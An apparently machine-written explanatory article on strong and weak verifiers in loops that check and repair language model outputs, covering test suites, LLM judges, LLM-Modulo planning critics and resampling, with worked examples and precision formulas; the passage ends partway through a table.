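# Strong and weak verifiers in loops that check and repair language model outputs

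## What strong and weak verifiers are, and how a check-and-repair loop works

A large language model (LLM) writes text on request, such as an essay, a travel plan, a database query or a program. Some of its output is wrong, and wrong output often reads as well as correct output. Many systems therefore check the output and return it to the model for another attempt if it fails. The model that produces the output is called the generator. The verifier is whatever judges the output, which can be a program run, a fixed rule, a proof checker, another language model or a person. This check-and-repair loop is now common in tools that write code, draw up plans or prove theorems.

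*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial AI agent, divides a check-and-repair loop into four stages. The model carries out an action. The system then observes the result through a different code path from the one that produced it, compares the observation with the original instruction, and either commits the result or issues a fix and observes again. The study emphasizes observation most. For example, if a model writes a spreadsheet formula that evaluates to the wrong number, the error shows up only when separate code reopens the file and reads the cell.

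How much the loop achieves depends on how reliable the verifier is. A strong verifier's verdicts are reliable enough to settle whether an output has the property being checked, while a weak verifier errs often enough that its verdict is only evidence. The two can be hard to tell apart because the same verifier can be strong when it rejects an output and weak when it accepts one.

### Three ways to check a sorting function

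Suppose the generator has to write a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. An execution-based check runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and compares the output with [1, 2, 3]. A rule-based check applies fixed conditions to the program's text, for instance that it parses as Python and that the function has the requested name. An LLM-based check uses a language model, called an LLM judge, to judge whether the program sorts correctly.

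An LLM judge can be asked any question that someone can put into words, including whether code is readable, while a program tests only what its author knew how to express. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe LLM judges as flexible but inconsistent and too easily swayed by how plausible an output looks. They describe executable checks as dependable where they apply, but narrow and a lot of work to design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using a deterministic check wherever one exists and keeping LLM judges for criteria that no mechanical check can decide.

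That is good advice, but a deterministic check can still be wrong. It gives the same answer every time, but as Afoud and Wu (2026), who build such checks into an agent in *VReAct*, point out, it passes any error that its rule does not express. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's own experiments, LLMs wrote small, deterministic Python functions to predict whether an answer to a competition mathematics problem was correct. The first set written by GPT-5.4 scored 38.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a checker accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. A search that kept revising the functions raised the score to 80.1, but even this better set was a weak verifier.

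### The direction and scope of reliability

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Much of the literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives, or type I and type II errors. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that fail. Either rate can be low while the other is high.

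A test suite is usually more reliable when it rejects a program than when it accepts one. If the sorting function crashes on [3, 1, 2], it is wrong, but if it passes ten tests, it may still fail on other lists. For example, a function that removes duplicates before sorting will pass every test in which no number repeats, and fail on [2, 2, 1]. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in training language models, cites a measurement of this problem on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The original tests accepted 15.3% of one set of programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had also rejected correct programs.

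Even very wide successful use of a program does not amount to a strong acceptance, as the sorting algorithm TimSort shows. It was the default in Python, Java and Android when de Gouw and de Boer, two researchers in formal verification, tried to prove the Java version correct. By their estimate, well over a billion computers, phones and cloud services used it. They could not complete the proof because the code had a bug. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute whose formal methods group de Boer headed, the code crashed on large inputs sorted in one specific way, and an earlier fix for the error had been wrong. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues later worked out the conditions for the crash and derived a version without the bug that ran no slower.

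A failed test can also be unreliable. A test may reject correct programs because it requires something the task never mentioned, such as a particular error message for an empty list. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade fixes to real software. The audit covered 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. This selection makes the figure much higher than it would be for the whole benchmark. Failing a test is strong grounds for rejecting a program only when the test checks what the task requires. A crash on valid input is more reliable evidence of an error than a mismatch with the expected output.

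A common checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. Its acceptances reliably show that an answer matches the key, but it also rejects some correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers of this kind. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only about 86% of correct answers. They missed the rest because the answers were in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". Huang and colleagues therefore kept every acceptance and sent only the rejections to a language model. This raised the share of correct answers recognised by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

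LLM judges don't all err in the same direction, though many lean towards accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi quote one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also cite a model trained to score mathematical solutions that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to. The error rates therefore have to be measured on the task at hand.

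A check can be conclusive and still cover only part of the task. A format rule can establish that the sorting function has the right name, but not that it sorts. If the task were to sort one particular list, a few lines of code could fully verify the output by confirming that it is in order and contains the same numbers, each as many times as in the original list. For a function that must sort any list, the same code verifies only the results for the lists tried. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi note, not that the statement captures the problem someone had in mind. Similarly, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that an interpreter runs a wrong program exactly as written.

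A verifier can miss even simple errors that fall outside its scope. In Afoud and Wu's agent, seven deterministic checks tested each answer for problems such as empty output, type errors and tool errors. The agent once submitted a placeholder, an ellipsis in brackets, as its answer, and it passed all seven checks. An LLM judge caught the error, and the researchers then added an eighth rule to detect it, using three lines of code.

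### Other meanings of "strong"

Authors define strong and weak verification differently. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes strong verification as resource-intensive and final, with a person reading the output line by line or trying it out in the real world. Weak verification is whatever runs fast and at scale. The paper includes quick execution of code in this category because such a run usually certifies a narrow aspect of the output. By this definition, the crash of the sorting function is a weak signal, even though nobody would overrule it. A human verdict can be final merely because the process stops there, and it may still be wrong because people miss bugs.

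Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, use "strong" in yet another way. Their system checks whether a room plan or a poster matches a description. An LLM writes many small, imperfect checking programs, and the system learns from about ten human-labelled examples how much weight to give each program's vote. They call the weighted vote a strong verifier. Its F1 score was up to seven times that of LLM judges, but it still makes mistakes, so in practice it is a better weak verifier. Research on planning uses the terms hard and soft critics for a related division.

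Reliability is the sense that matters for deciding what a loop may do with a verdict. Cost matters for deciding how often to ask.

### The loop, step by step

If rejections and acceptances differ in reliability, a loop should treat them differently. One way to write this down is as follows.

```
kept = empty list
candidate = generate(task)

while budget remains:
    hard = run the checks that reject reliably
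    if hard.failed:
        candidate = repair(candidate, hard.message)
        continue

    weak = run the weak checks
    add candidate to kept, with weak.verdict and a record of every check
    if weak.passed:
        mark the entry "tentative"
        leave the loop
    candidate = repair(candidate, weak.message)   # old one stays in kept

for each entry in kept, tentative ones first:
    if a strong check accepts it: return it as "verified"
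    if a strong check rejects it: remove it

if a tentative entry remains: return it, labelled "tentative"
otherwise: abstain
```

In the sorting function example, the first version crashes on an empty list, and the error message goes back to the generator. The generator then repairs the function, which means revising the rejected output, usually with the verifier's feedback. The second version passes every run, but an LLM judge then reports that it mishandles negative numbers. The judge may be wrong, so the loop keeps the second version while the generator writes a third, in case the third is worse. Whichever version the judge eventually approves is a tentative output, meaning that it has failed no reliable check but only weak verifiers have approved it. It becomes a verified output if, for example, a proof shows that for every possible list the result is in order and contains the same elements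 as the input.

A designer can do the most damage when sorting checks into "hard" and "weak". Tests that an LLM wrote on the spot do not count as hard by default. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which LLMs wrote new tests to repair leaky test suites, and 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A loop that treats such a test as authoritative will prompt the generator to break working code.

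Running the checks with reliable rejections first also saves money. In a pilot by Afoud and Wu, a small model answered questions that each required four linked look-ups, and LLM judges examined only what had passed the free deterministic checks. The deterministic checks issued 24 rejections, 8 of which led to a changed answer that then passed. The judges issued 3 rejections, 1 of which led to such a correction. The pilot covered only five questions, so these counts are at most suggestive.

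The record needs to contain more than "passed", because that label can conceal a check that never ran. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution. LLMs propose what to check, carry out the checks and review the evidence, but ordinary code computes the verdict from the results. The system assigns one of five labels to the final output.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
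| Verified | Every required check holds, on conclusive evidence that includes the delivered result itself |
| Supported | Every required check holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | No required check fails, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check crashed or timed out, or the only evidence is the log of the agent's actions |
| Refuted | A required condition fails, on conclusive evidence |

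An inconclusive objection does not count as a refutation here, and the loop above keeps the old candidate out of the same caution. A crashed check does not count as a pass either. The labels were better than numerical scores from the same model for choosing among five attempts at a command-line task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, Sun and colleagues report that the labels led to a good choice 30 times and the scores 24 times. The counting method somewhat favors the labels, because a task counted as a success if any top-ranked attempt was correct, and a ranking with few levels produces more ties than a decimal score. The labels also depend on how well an LLM drew up the list of requirements, since an output can be labeled "verified" when the list omits the condition it violates.

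*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses only two verdicts, met and unmet. If a criterion is still undecided when the budget runs out, it counts as unmet, with a marker to show that evidence was missing. This is safer when a false acceptance would do a lot of harm. But anyone who ignores the marker will mistake missing evidence for a failed criterion, and in a repair loop that mistake sends good work back for revision.

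The last line of the pseudocode, abstention, lets the loop stop without returning an answer that failed its checks. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agents without verification produced no answer in any run. They repeated themselves until they reached a step limit or the provider's token limit. The version with deterministic checks and no planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. The checked agents also had a simpler safeguard that blocked repeated actions, which may explain part of the improvement. Afoud and Wu say they cannot separate the two effects.

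### How much a pass is worth

Someone who receives an accepted output wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This likelihood is the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Neither of the verifier's error rates alone gives the precision, because it also depends on the share of all outputs that were correct before checking.

Suppose a generator produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are correct. A judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so its false-rejection rate is 10% and its false-acceptance rate is 20%. It accepts 27 correct outputs (90% of 30) and 14 wrong ones (20% of 70). Correct outputs make up 66% of the 41 it accepts, up from 30% of the original 100, but about a third of the accepted outputs are still wrong. The judge's rejections are much more reliable, since 56 of the 59 outputs it rejects are wrong.

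In general, if a share *p* of the outputs is correct, the judge passes a share *a* of the correct ones, and its false-acceptance rate is *b*, then

precision of acceptance = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

How often a judge's approval is right depends on the generator as well as the judge. If a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and 80 of 100 outputs are correct, it accepts 72 correct and 4 wrong, so 95% of the accepted outputs are correct. If only 10 of the 100 are correct, it accepts 9 correct and 18 wrong, so a third of the accepted outputs are correct. Testing the judge on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its approval is on hard ones, even if its error rates stay the same, which they may not.

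The formula also gives a second reason to start with checks whose rejections are reliable. If a test run removes 35 of the 70 wrong outputs before the judge starts, the judge accepts 27 correct outputs and 7 wrong ones, and precision rises from 66% to 79%. This assumes that the judge does as well on the wrong outputs that passed the tests as on wrong outputs in general. Errors that pass the tests are probably harder to detect, so the real gain would be smaller. Asking one judge several times has a similar limit, because repeated verdicts add evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

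Measurements on working agents are similar to the invented example, or worse. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten LLM agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they rebuilt the machine's state at the first complete solution and applied the official grader to determine whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time. The checks passed 90.25% of correct solutions, almost exactly the same rate as the judge above, but caught only 61.43% of wrong ones. As a result, just 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. These figures are averages over agents, and they imply that very roughly three in ten first solutions were right. LLM judges decided where each solution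 was complete and what each check had concluded, so the study relies partly on weak verifiers, though not for the grader's verdicts.

For an agent in that position, "I checked it and found no problem" is close to a coin toss.

### Verdict and feedback

A verifier in a loop gives a verdict, which determines whether the output may proceed, and feedback, which the generator uses for the next attempt. A verifier that gives excellent verdicts can give useless feedback, and vice versa.

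Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the content of the verifier's message while keeping its verdicts the same. Two small open models had to plan moves in a text adventure game, with four attempts at each of 50 games, and the game engine determined without error whether a move was legal. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, won 28% of the games when the message reported only that a command was not admissible. It won 36% when the message also gave the position and text of the faulty command, and 72% when the message added a list of legal moves at that point. Writing the same content as ordinary prose instead of labelled data fields made little difference, with 70% of games won. Most of the improvement came from the list of legal moves, which a game engine can supply much more easily than most verifiers can. A failed test of a sorting function,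 for example, can report the input, the expected list and the actual list, but it cannot list the correct edits.

Even when an error message is accurate, repair may not be the best use of the next attempt. The alternative is resampling, which draws a fresh output for the same task without showing the generator its earlier attempt. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared the two on Lean proofs, where the verdict on the formal statement is as strong as a verdict can be. Over four attempts per problem, the model Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 hard problems when the prompt only asked for a correct proof. When the prompt also showed the model's own failed proof, it solved 18, often copying the failure. Adding the compiler's error message raised the total to 40. An error message from a different problem raised it only to 26 or 27, depending on how the message was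 chosen. The content of the right message therefore mattered, but its benefit never exceeded the loss from showing the failed proof.

A check produces a useful message only when the output fails it. In a side experiment, Ray and Goyal gave the loop one visible test for each of 15 programming tasks and kept the full test suite hidden. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test on every task, so the loop stopped after one attempt each time. One of those answers failed a hidden test, but no wording of the feedback could have helped because the loop had no failure to report.

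## Planning with sound critics and LLM critics

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. If someone has written down what each action requires and changes, a program can check step by step whether the plan works. A program can't check in the same way whether a traveller will like a planned trip. *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop that addresses both questions. The design, called LLM-Modulo, was an early explicit attempt to put reliable and fallible checkers in one loop and give them different powers.

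### Generator, critics and controller

The generator produces a candidate plan from the problem description. A bank of verifiers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics, then checks the plan. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the resources suffice. Soft critics check style, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences. An LLM may serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one. A plan counts as a solution once all the hard critics accept it, so a correct plan can reach the user even if an LLM critic rejects its style.

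A controller collects the critics' messages and turns them into the next prompt. It can pass them on as they are, have an LLM summarise them, or word the prompt so that the generator tries a different kind of plan. LLMs also translate plans into whatever format a critic needs. People stay out of this inner loop, partly because taking part would use too much of their time and partly because a person who keeps prompting may give away the answer without noticing. A domain expert approves the domain model once, and the user helps complete each request before planning starts.

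The usual hard critic for formal plans is VAL, a plan validator. It checks plans for problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocks World, a standard test domain, a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The generator proposes to pick up A and stack it on B. VAL simulates the plan and stops at the first action, because the hand can pick up a block only when nothing is on it. The error message includes the action and the unmet precondition. The generator then adds two steps that move C to the table, and VAL accepts the new plan.

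This acceptance is much stronger evidence of correctness than a sorting function passing ten tests. The plan has one starting state and each action has one outcome, so a single simulation covers everything the plan has to do.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the loop's soundness, the guarantee that it returns only correct plans, comes from the hard critics alone. A poor generator makes the loop fail more often, but it cannot make the loop return a plan that VAL would reject. The argument is valid, but as they acknowledge, the guarantee is relative to the domain model. If the PDDL file omits that block C is too heavy for the robot's hand, VAL will accept a plan that requires the robot to lift it.

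### A trip to Myrtle Beach

Everyday planning problems rarely come with a PDDL file. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues adapted the loop to TravelPlanner in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024). TravelPlanner is a benchmark of trip requests in ordinary language, with databases of flights, restaurants and accommodation. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one traveller, from 13 to 15 March 2022, on a budget of $1,400. The run below is invented but follows the study's critics and how it combines them.

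- **Round 1.** The generator writes an itinerary and an LLM converts it into a structured record. The record has no dinner entry for the second day, so the format critic fails it. This critic goes first because the others can't read an incomplete record.
- **Round 2.** The record is complete, but the trip costs $1,520 and includes the same restaurant twice. The budget critic and the restaurant-diversity critic both fail it. The controller adds both messages to the original prompt.
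- **Round 3.** The new plan has a cheaper room and a different restaurant. The room requires a stay of at least three nights, though, and the trip has two, so the accommodation critic fails the plan.
- **Round 4.** With another room the trip costs $1,390. Every critic accepts the plan and the loop returns it.

The plan now satisfies every written constraint, but it may still send the traveller to a restaurant that is closed on Monday 14 March. No critic could have caught this, because the restaurant data include the name, average cost, cuisines, rating and city, but not opening hours.

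In this version of the loop, every critic had to accept the plan, including those that check commonsense constraints such as varied restaurants. Gundawar and colleagues class these as style, or soft, critics, although they are ordinary code. "Hard" and "soft" describe what a critic checks, not how reliable it is. For example, a soft critic that counts repeated restaurants in a few lines of code is a strong verifier of that narrow property. An LLM may be a weak verifier even when it does a hard critic's job, such as judging whether a plan is executable.

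### What the written constraints leave out

The constraint missing from a critic can be the main goal of the task. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, later ran the loop in four domains. In one, the task is to schedule meetings with as many friends as possible. The critic for this domain checks only that the schedule is feasible, so it would pass a feasible schedule that misses most of the friends.

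Writing down more criteria can improve an evaluator but still leave it a weak verifier of whether a trip is good. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combined detailed criteria for travel plans into a single score, partly because earlier benchmarks did poorly at assessing whether a plan was feasible and engaging. Its evaluator did better than several LLM judges but agreed with travel experts only 60.75% of the time.

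Users also leave things out of their requests, including trade-offs they would accept. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tests agents on requests with such unstated trade-offs. The planner gets a fixed specification and cannot ask the user about it, and the user receives the first legal plan that satisfies it. Someone who asked for a trip under $1,400 might gladly pay $1,420 to avoid a night at an airport, but a loop with a perfect budget critic will never offer that plan.

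### Experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known results for LLM-Modulo are success rates of 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, a domain where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The 2024 position paper cites them from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study by the same group. GPT-4 generated the plans, VAL checked them, and the loop allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

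| Domain | GPT-4, one prompt with an example | Earlier failures solved with VAL's feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 206 of 600 (34%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocks World | 26 of 600 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

GPT-4 had already failed all 50 tasks in each domain, so the 82% for Blocks World is the share of failures that the loop fixed, and the overall success rate would be higher. If the 50 were typical failures, GPT-4 with VAL would solve about 88% of Blocks World tasks (34% on the first attempt, plus 82% of the remaining 66%) and about 74% of Logistics tasks. A separate experiment in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) supports the Blocks World estimate. On 100 random Blocks World tasks, GPT-4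 solved 40 without a loop and 88 with VAL.

Mystery Blocks World has the same rules as Blocks World but uses misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". The names don't affect VAL, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan for it to accept, and a sound critic cannot make up for that.

GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 tasks with VAL's verdict alone, 43 when the message also described the first error, and 43 when it described all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues call the effect of the added detail minimal, though a real difference of moderate size would be hard to detect with 50 tasks. None of these messages included a correct next step, but LLM-Modulo allows "constructive" critics that suggest part of a plan. The list of legal moves that helped so much in Ray and Goyal's text adventure was a message of that kind.

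The gains on TravelPlanner were large in relative terms, but most plans still failed. On 180 requests, with up to 10 rounds and all the necessary data in the prompt, the loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 plans to 37. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from no correct plans to 9. Other prompting methods for the same model, which ask it to reason step by step or reflect on its mistakes, had produced at most one correct plan. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 5 correct plans with only the commonsense critics, 3 with only the hard critics, and 2 with only the format critic. The full set of critics did best, but the counts are too small to rank the partial sets.

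The four-domain study used three models and compared a single direct prompt with the loop, which again ran for up to 10 rounds. All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### An LLM in the hard critic's place

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the loop on the same 100 tasks with GPT-4 itself in place of VAL. This version solved 55 tasks, compared with 88 with VAL and 40 without a loop. Part of the small gain over no loop may have come from the extra attempts.

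GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 54 of those were correct, so its precision of acceptance was 59%. It approved 54 of the 55 correct final plans and 38 of the 45 wrong ones. The second figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 approved wrong plans, because a plan usually became final when GPT-4 approved it, and the count leaves out wrong drafts that it rejected earlier. The precision is unaffected because every approved plan was final.

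*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) tested an LLM verifier on Mystery Blocks World, a version of Blocks World with misleading names. The verifier caught all 100 plans that contained an impossible action and 98 of 100 that missed the goal, but it also rejected 97 of 100 correct plans. A loop with this verifier would send almost every correct plan back for repair, which can damage the plan.

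Kambhampati and colleagues took such results to mean that LLMs cannot verify plans, but LLMs can now verify short ones. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark that includes Blocks World. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o on the same plans. Their figures imply that GPT-5 passed about 1 in 200 invalid plans. But PlanBench's Blocks World tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so we can infer little from this result about how well GPT-5 would check a plan of several hundred steps.

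### Critics that an LLM wrote

An LLM can also write the checking program. Gundawar and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each travel critic, the available data and functions, and the plan format, and asked it for code. It wrote eight critics, four for hard constraints such as the budget and four for commonsense constraints. After small corrections, typically to syntax or function calls, they worked as well as the existing critics.

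This makes sound critics easier to build, but it doesn't show that an LLM's critics are sound. The researchers knew the corrections were sufficient because they had working critics to compare with, which they wouldn't have in a new domain. A compiler will catch a syntax error, but not a budget critic that counts only one dinner however many people are travelling. Such a critic would judge the Myrtle Beach trip correctly but approve group trips that go over budget. Soundness then depends on whoever reviews the code. In LLM-Modulo that is the domain expert, who reviews each critic only once because the loop reuses it for every plan.

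Without expert review, a formal check can be less accurate than an LLM's direct opinion. Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model and its goal into a logical formula. A program called a model checker then tested whether the model satisfied the formula. This method was right 95.89% of the time, excluding the 6.87% of plans for which it gave no verdict, while GPT-5's direct judgement was right 99.59% of the time. Most of the errors were false rejections, but some translations passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. The model checker is deterministic, so the translation is the likely source of error. Each plan gets a new translation, so no expert can approve it in advance.

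### The same code as critic and grader

The TravelPlanner result is open to objection because Gundawar and colleagues built their critics from the benchmark's own evaluation rules, which also graded the final plans. The loop could use these rules up to ten times, while the methods it outperformed had no access to them. The four-domain study also used benchmark code for its critics.

The rise from 4.4% to 20.6% therefore mostly measures the benefit of access to the checker. It does not show how much the critics' messages contributed. One way to find out would be to generate ten fresh plans and return the first that passes every critic, but the travel study reports no such comparison.

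The best reply is that a real travel service would have this access. The budget is in the user's request and the minimum stay is in the accommodation data, so a program can check both before the user sees a plan. The critics that GPT-4-Turbo wrote also suggest that a developer could have built the checks without the benchmark's code. This evidence is limited, because the researchers tested those critics against the existing ones and do not report how many requests a loop would solve with them.

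The reply justifies the design, but 20.6% is not an estimate of how many travellers would get a workable trip. The objection matters less in Blocks World. VAL was both critic and grader there too, but a valid plan for a given PDDL model is by definition one that passes the simulation.

Sharing code between the critic and the grader also makes errors in that code harder to notice. The four-domain study by Gundawar and colleagues describes a benchmark grader that wrongly assumed each task had only one solution. If the same code also serves as a critic, the loop sends a correct alternative back for repair, and the error can't be detected from the final score.

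### When the rounds run out

The loop between GPT-4 and VAL ran for all 15 rounds without producing a valid plan on 9 of the 50 Blocks World tasks, 15 of the Logistics tasks and 45 of the Mystery tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues say that the loop returns only plans that have passed VAL. It must therefore return nothing for these tasks.

The travel loop seems to have worked differently. With GPT-4-Turbo, it delivered a plan for all 180 requests, but only 37 passed the final grading. When the 10 rounds ended, it evidently submitted a plan that the critics had not accepted. This is reasonable on a benchmark that counts both wrong and missing plans as failures. It would be dangerous for a traveller, because the guarantee covers only accepted plans and about four in five delivered plans were wrong. If the loop had withheld every plan its critics rejected, the traveller would have received far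 fewer plans, but all of them would have satisfied every written constraint.

The system can also return the best rejected plan with a list of the constraints it violates. A user who knows that a planned trip is $20 over budget may still find the plan useful.

### Newer models

The claim in the position paper's title, that LLMs can't plan, no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools or a repair loop, solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When random strings replaced the meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still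 solved 231, although in half of the domains it often recognised the underlying puzzle.

A better generator needs fewer rounds of checking and repair, but the user still needs a sound validator to know which plans to trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard invalid plans because nothing guarantees that an LLM's plan is valid.

How much the surrounding system adds now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a group of LLM agents that work through PDDL on four PlanBench domains. With GPT-5.4, the agents solved every task in three domains, including Mystery Blocks World, and more than 90% in the fourth, while the model alone did much worse. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the agents raised the average from 77% to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without them.

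Some later work uses the name LLM-Modulo for a different arrangement. In *SokoBench* (2026), a study of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the LLM only describes the puzzle in PDDL, using a domain file that people wrote and verified. A parser checks that the description is well formed, and a conventional planner finds the solution. That solution is correct for the puzzle as described, but a well-formed description can put a wall in the wrong place. Kambhampati and colleagues had presented their loop as an alternative to this use of LLMs as translators.

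Success on formal tasks has not carried over to planning ordinary trips. *LiveGeo* (2026) tests whether agents can plan trips that meet a user's constraints. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.1% for consistency in judging whether a trip was feasible, but only about 19–21% on most measures of the route.

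## Sampling programs until the tests pass

The simplest loop around a code generator samples new programs, without repairing failed ones, until one passes its unit tests, and then returns that program. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with known results.

This helps because a model that fails a task once may solve it on another try. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was correct 27% of the time on average. Coverage, the probability that at least one of several samples is correct, was 61% with ten samples and reached 98% with thousands. But the user receives only one answer, which the verifier has to pick from the samples.

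### What a test suite misses

As with the sorting function, a failed test is usually reliable evidence of a bug, but a program that passes may still fail on inputs the tests didn't cover. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by running the same programs through a larger test suite.

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises with only a few tests for each exercise. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain the same exercises with many more tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the new inputs came from a language model and automatic mutation, and the expected results came from reference solutions. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is probably a false acceptance by the original tests.

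*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives examples of incorrect programs that passed their tests. One exercise is to sort a list of number words in ascending order. A program by Code Llama 7B passed even though it dropped repeated words, like the hypothetical sort described earlier. Another exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off everything after the decimal point passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

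Some failures on the extended tests are less clear-cut. One program produced the right sequence of numbers but took too long on large inputs. Another stopped with an error when given an empty list, but the tests expected it to return an empty list. The exercises often don't specify what should happen in such cases.

### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl and colleagues examined whether a weak model can match a strong one if it makes enough attempts. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether the accepted programs were correct, and estimated each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts. In many cases, the weak model's estimated accuracy was still lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

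Resampling produces more programs that pass the tests, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, no amount of resampling will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is correct, *t* the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. The chance that a sample is both correct and accepted is then

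*a* = *tp*,

and the chance that the tests accept it at all is

*s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The loop returns a correct program on its third attempt if the tests reject the first two samples and the third is both correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − *s*)²*a*. Adding up the same expression for every attempt from the first to the *N*th gives a geometric series:

success after *N* samples = *a* + (1 − *s*)*a* + … + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)*a* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

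The second factor is the probability that at least one sample has passed, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the precision of acceptance. It doesn't depend on *N*, so it is the upper limit on the product. The formula also holds for a loop that draws all *N* samples first and picks one of the passing programs at random, because this is the same as taking the first passing program in a shuffled list.

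Suppose a generator writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. Then *a* = 0.2, *s* = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the ceiling is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%.

| Samples allowed | Coverage | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 49% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
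| 8 | 83% | 66% | 27% | 7% |
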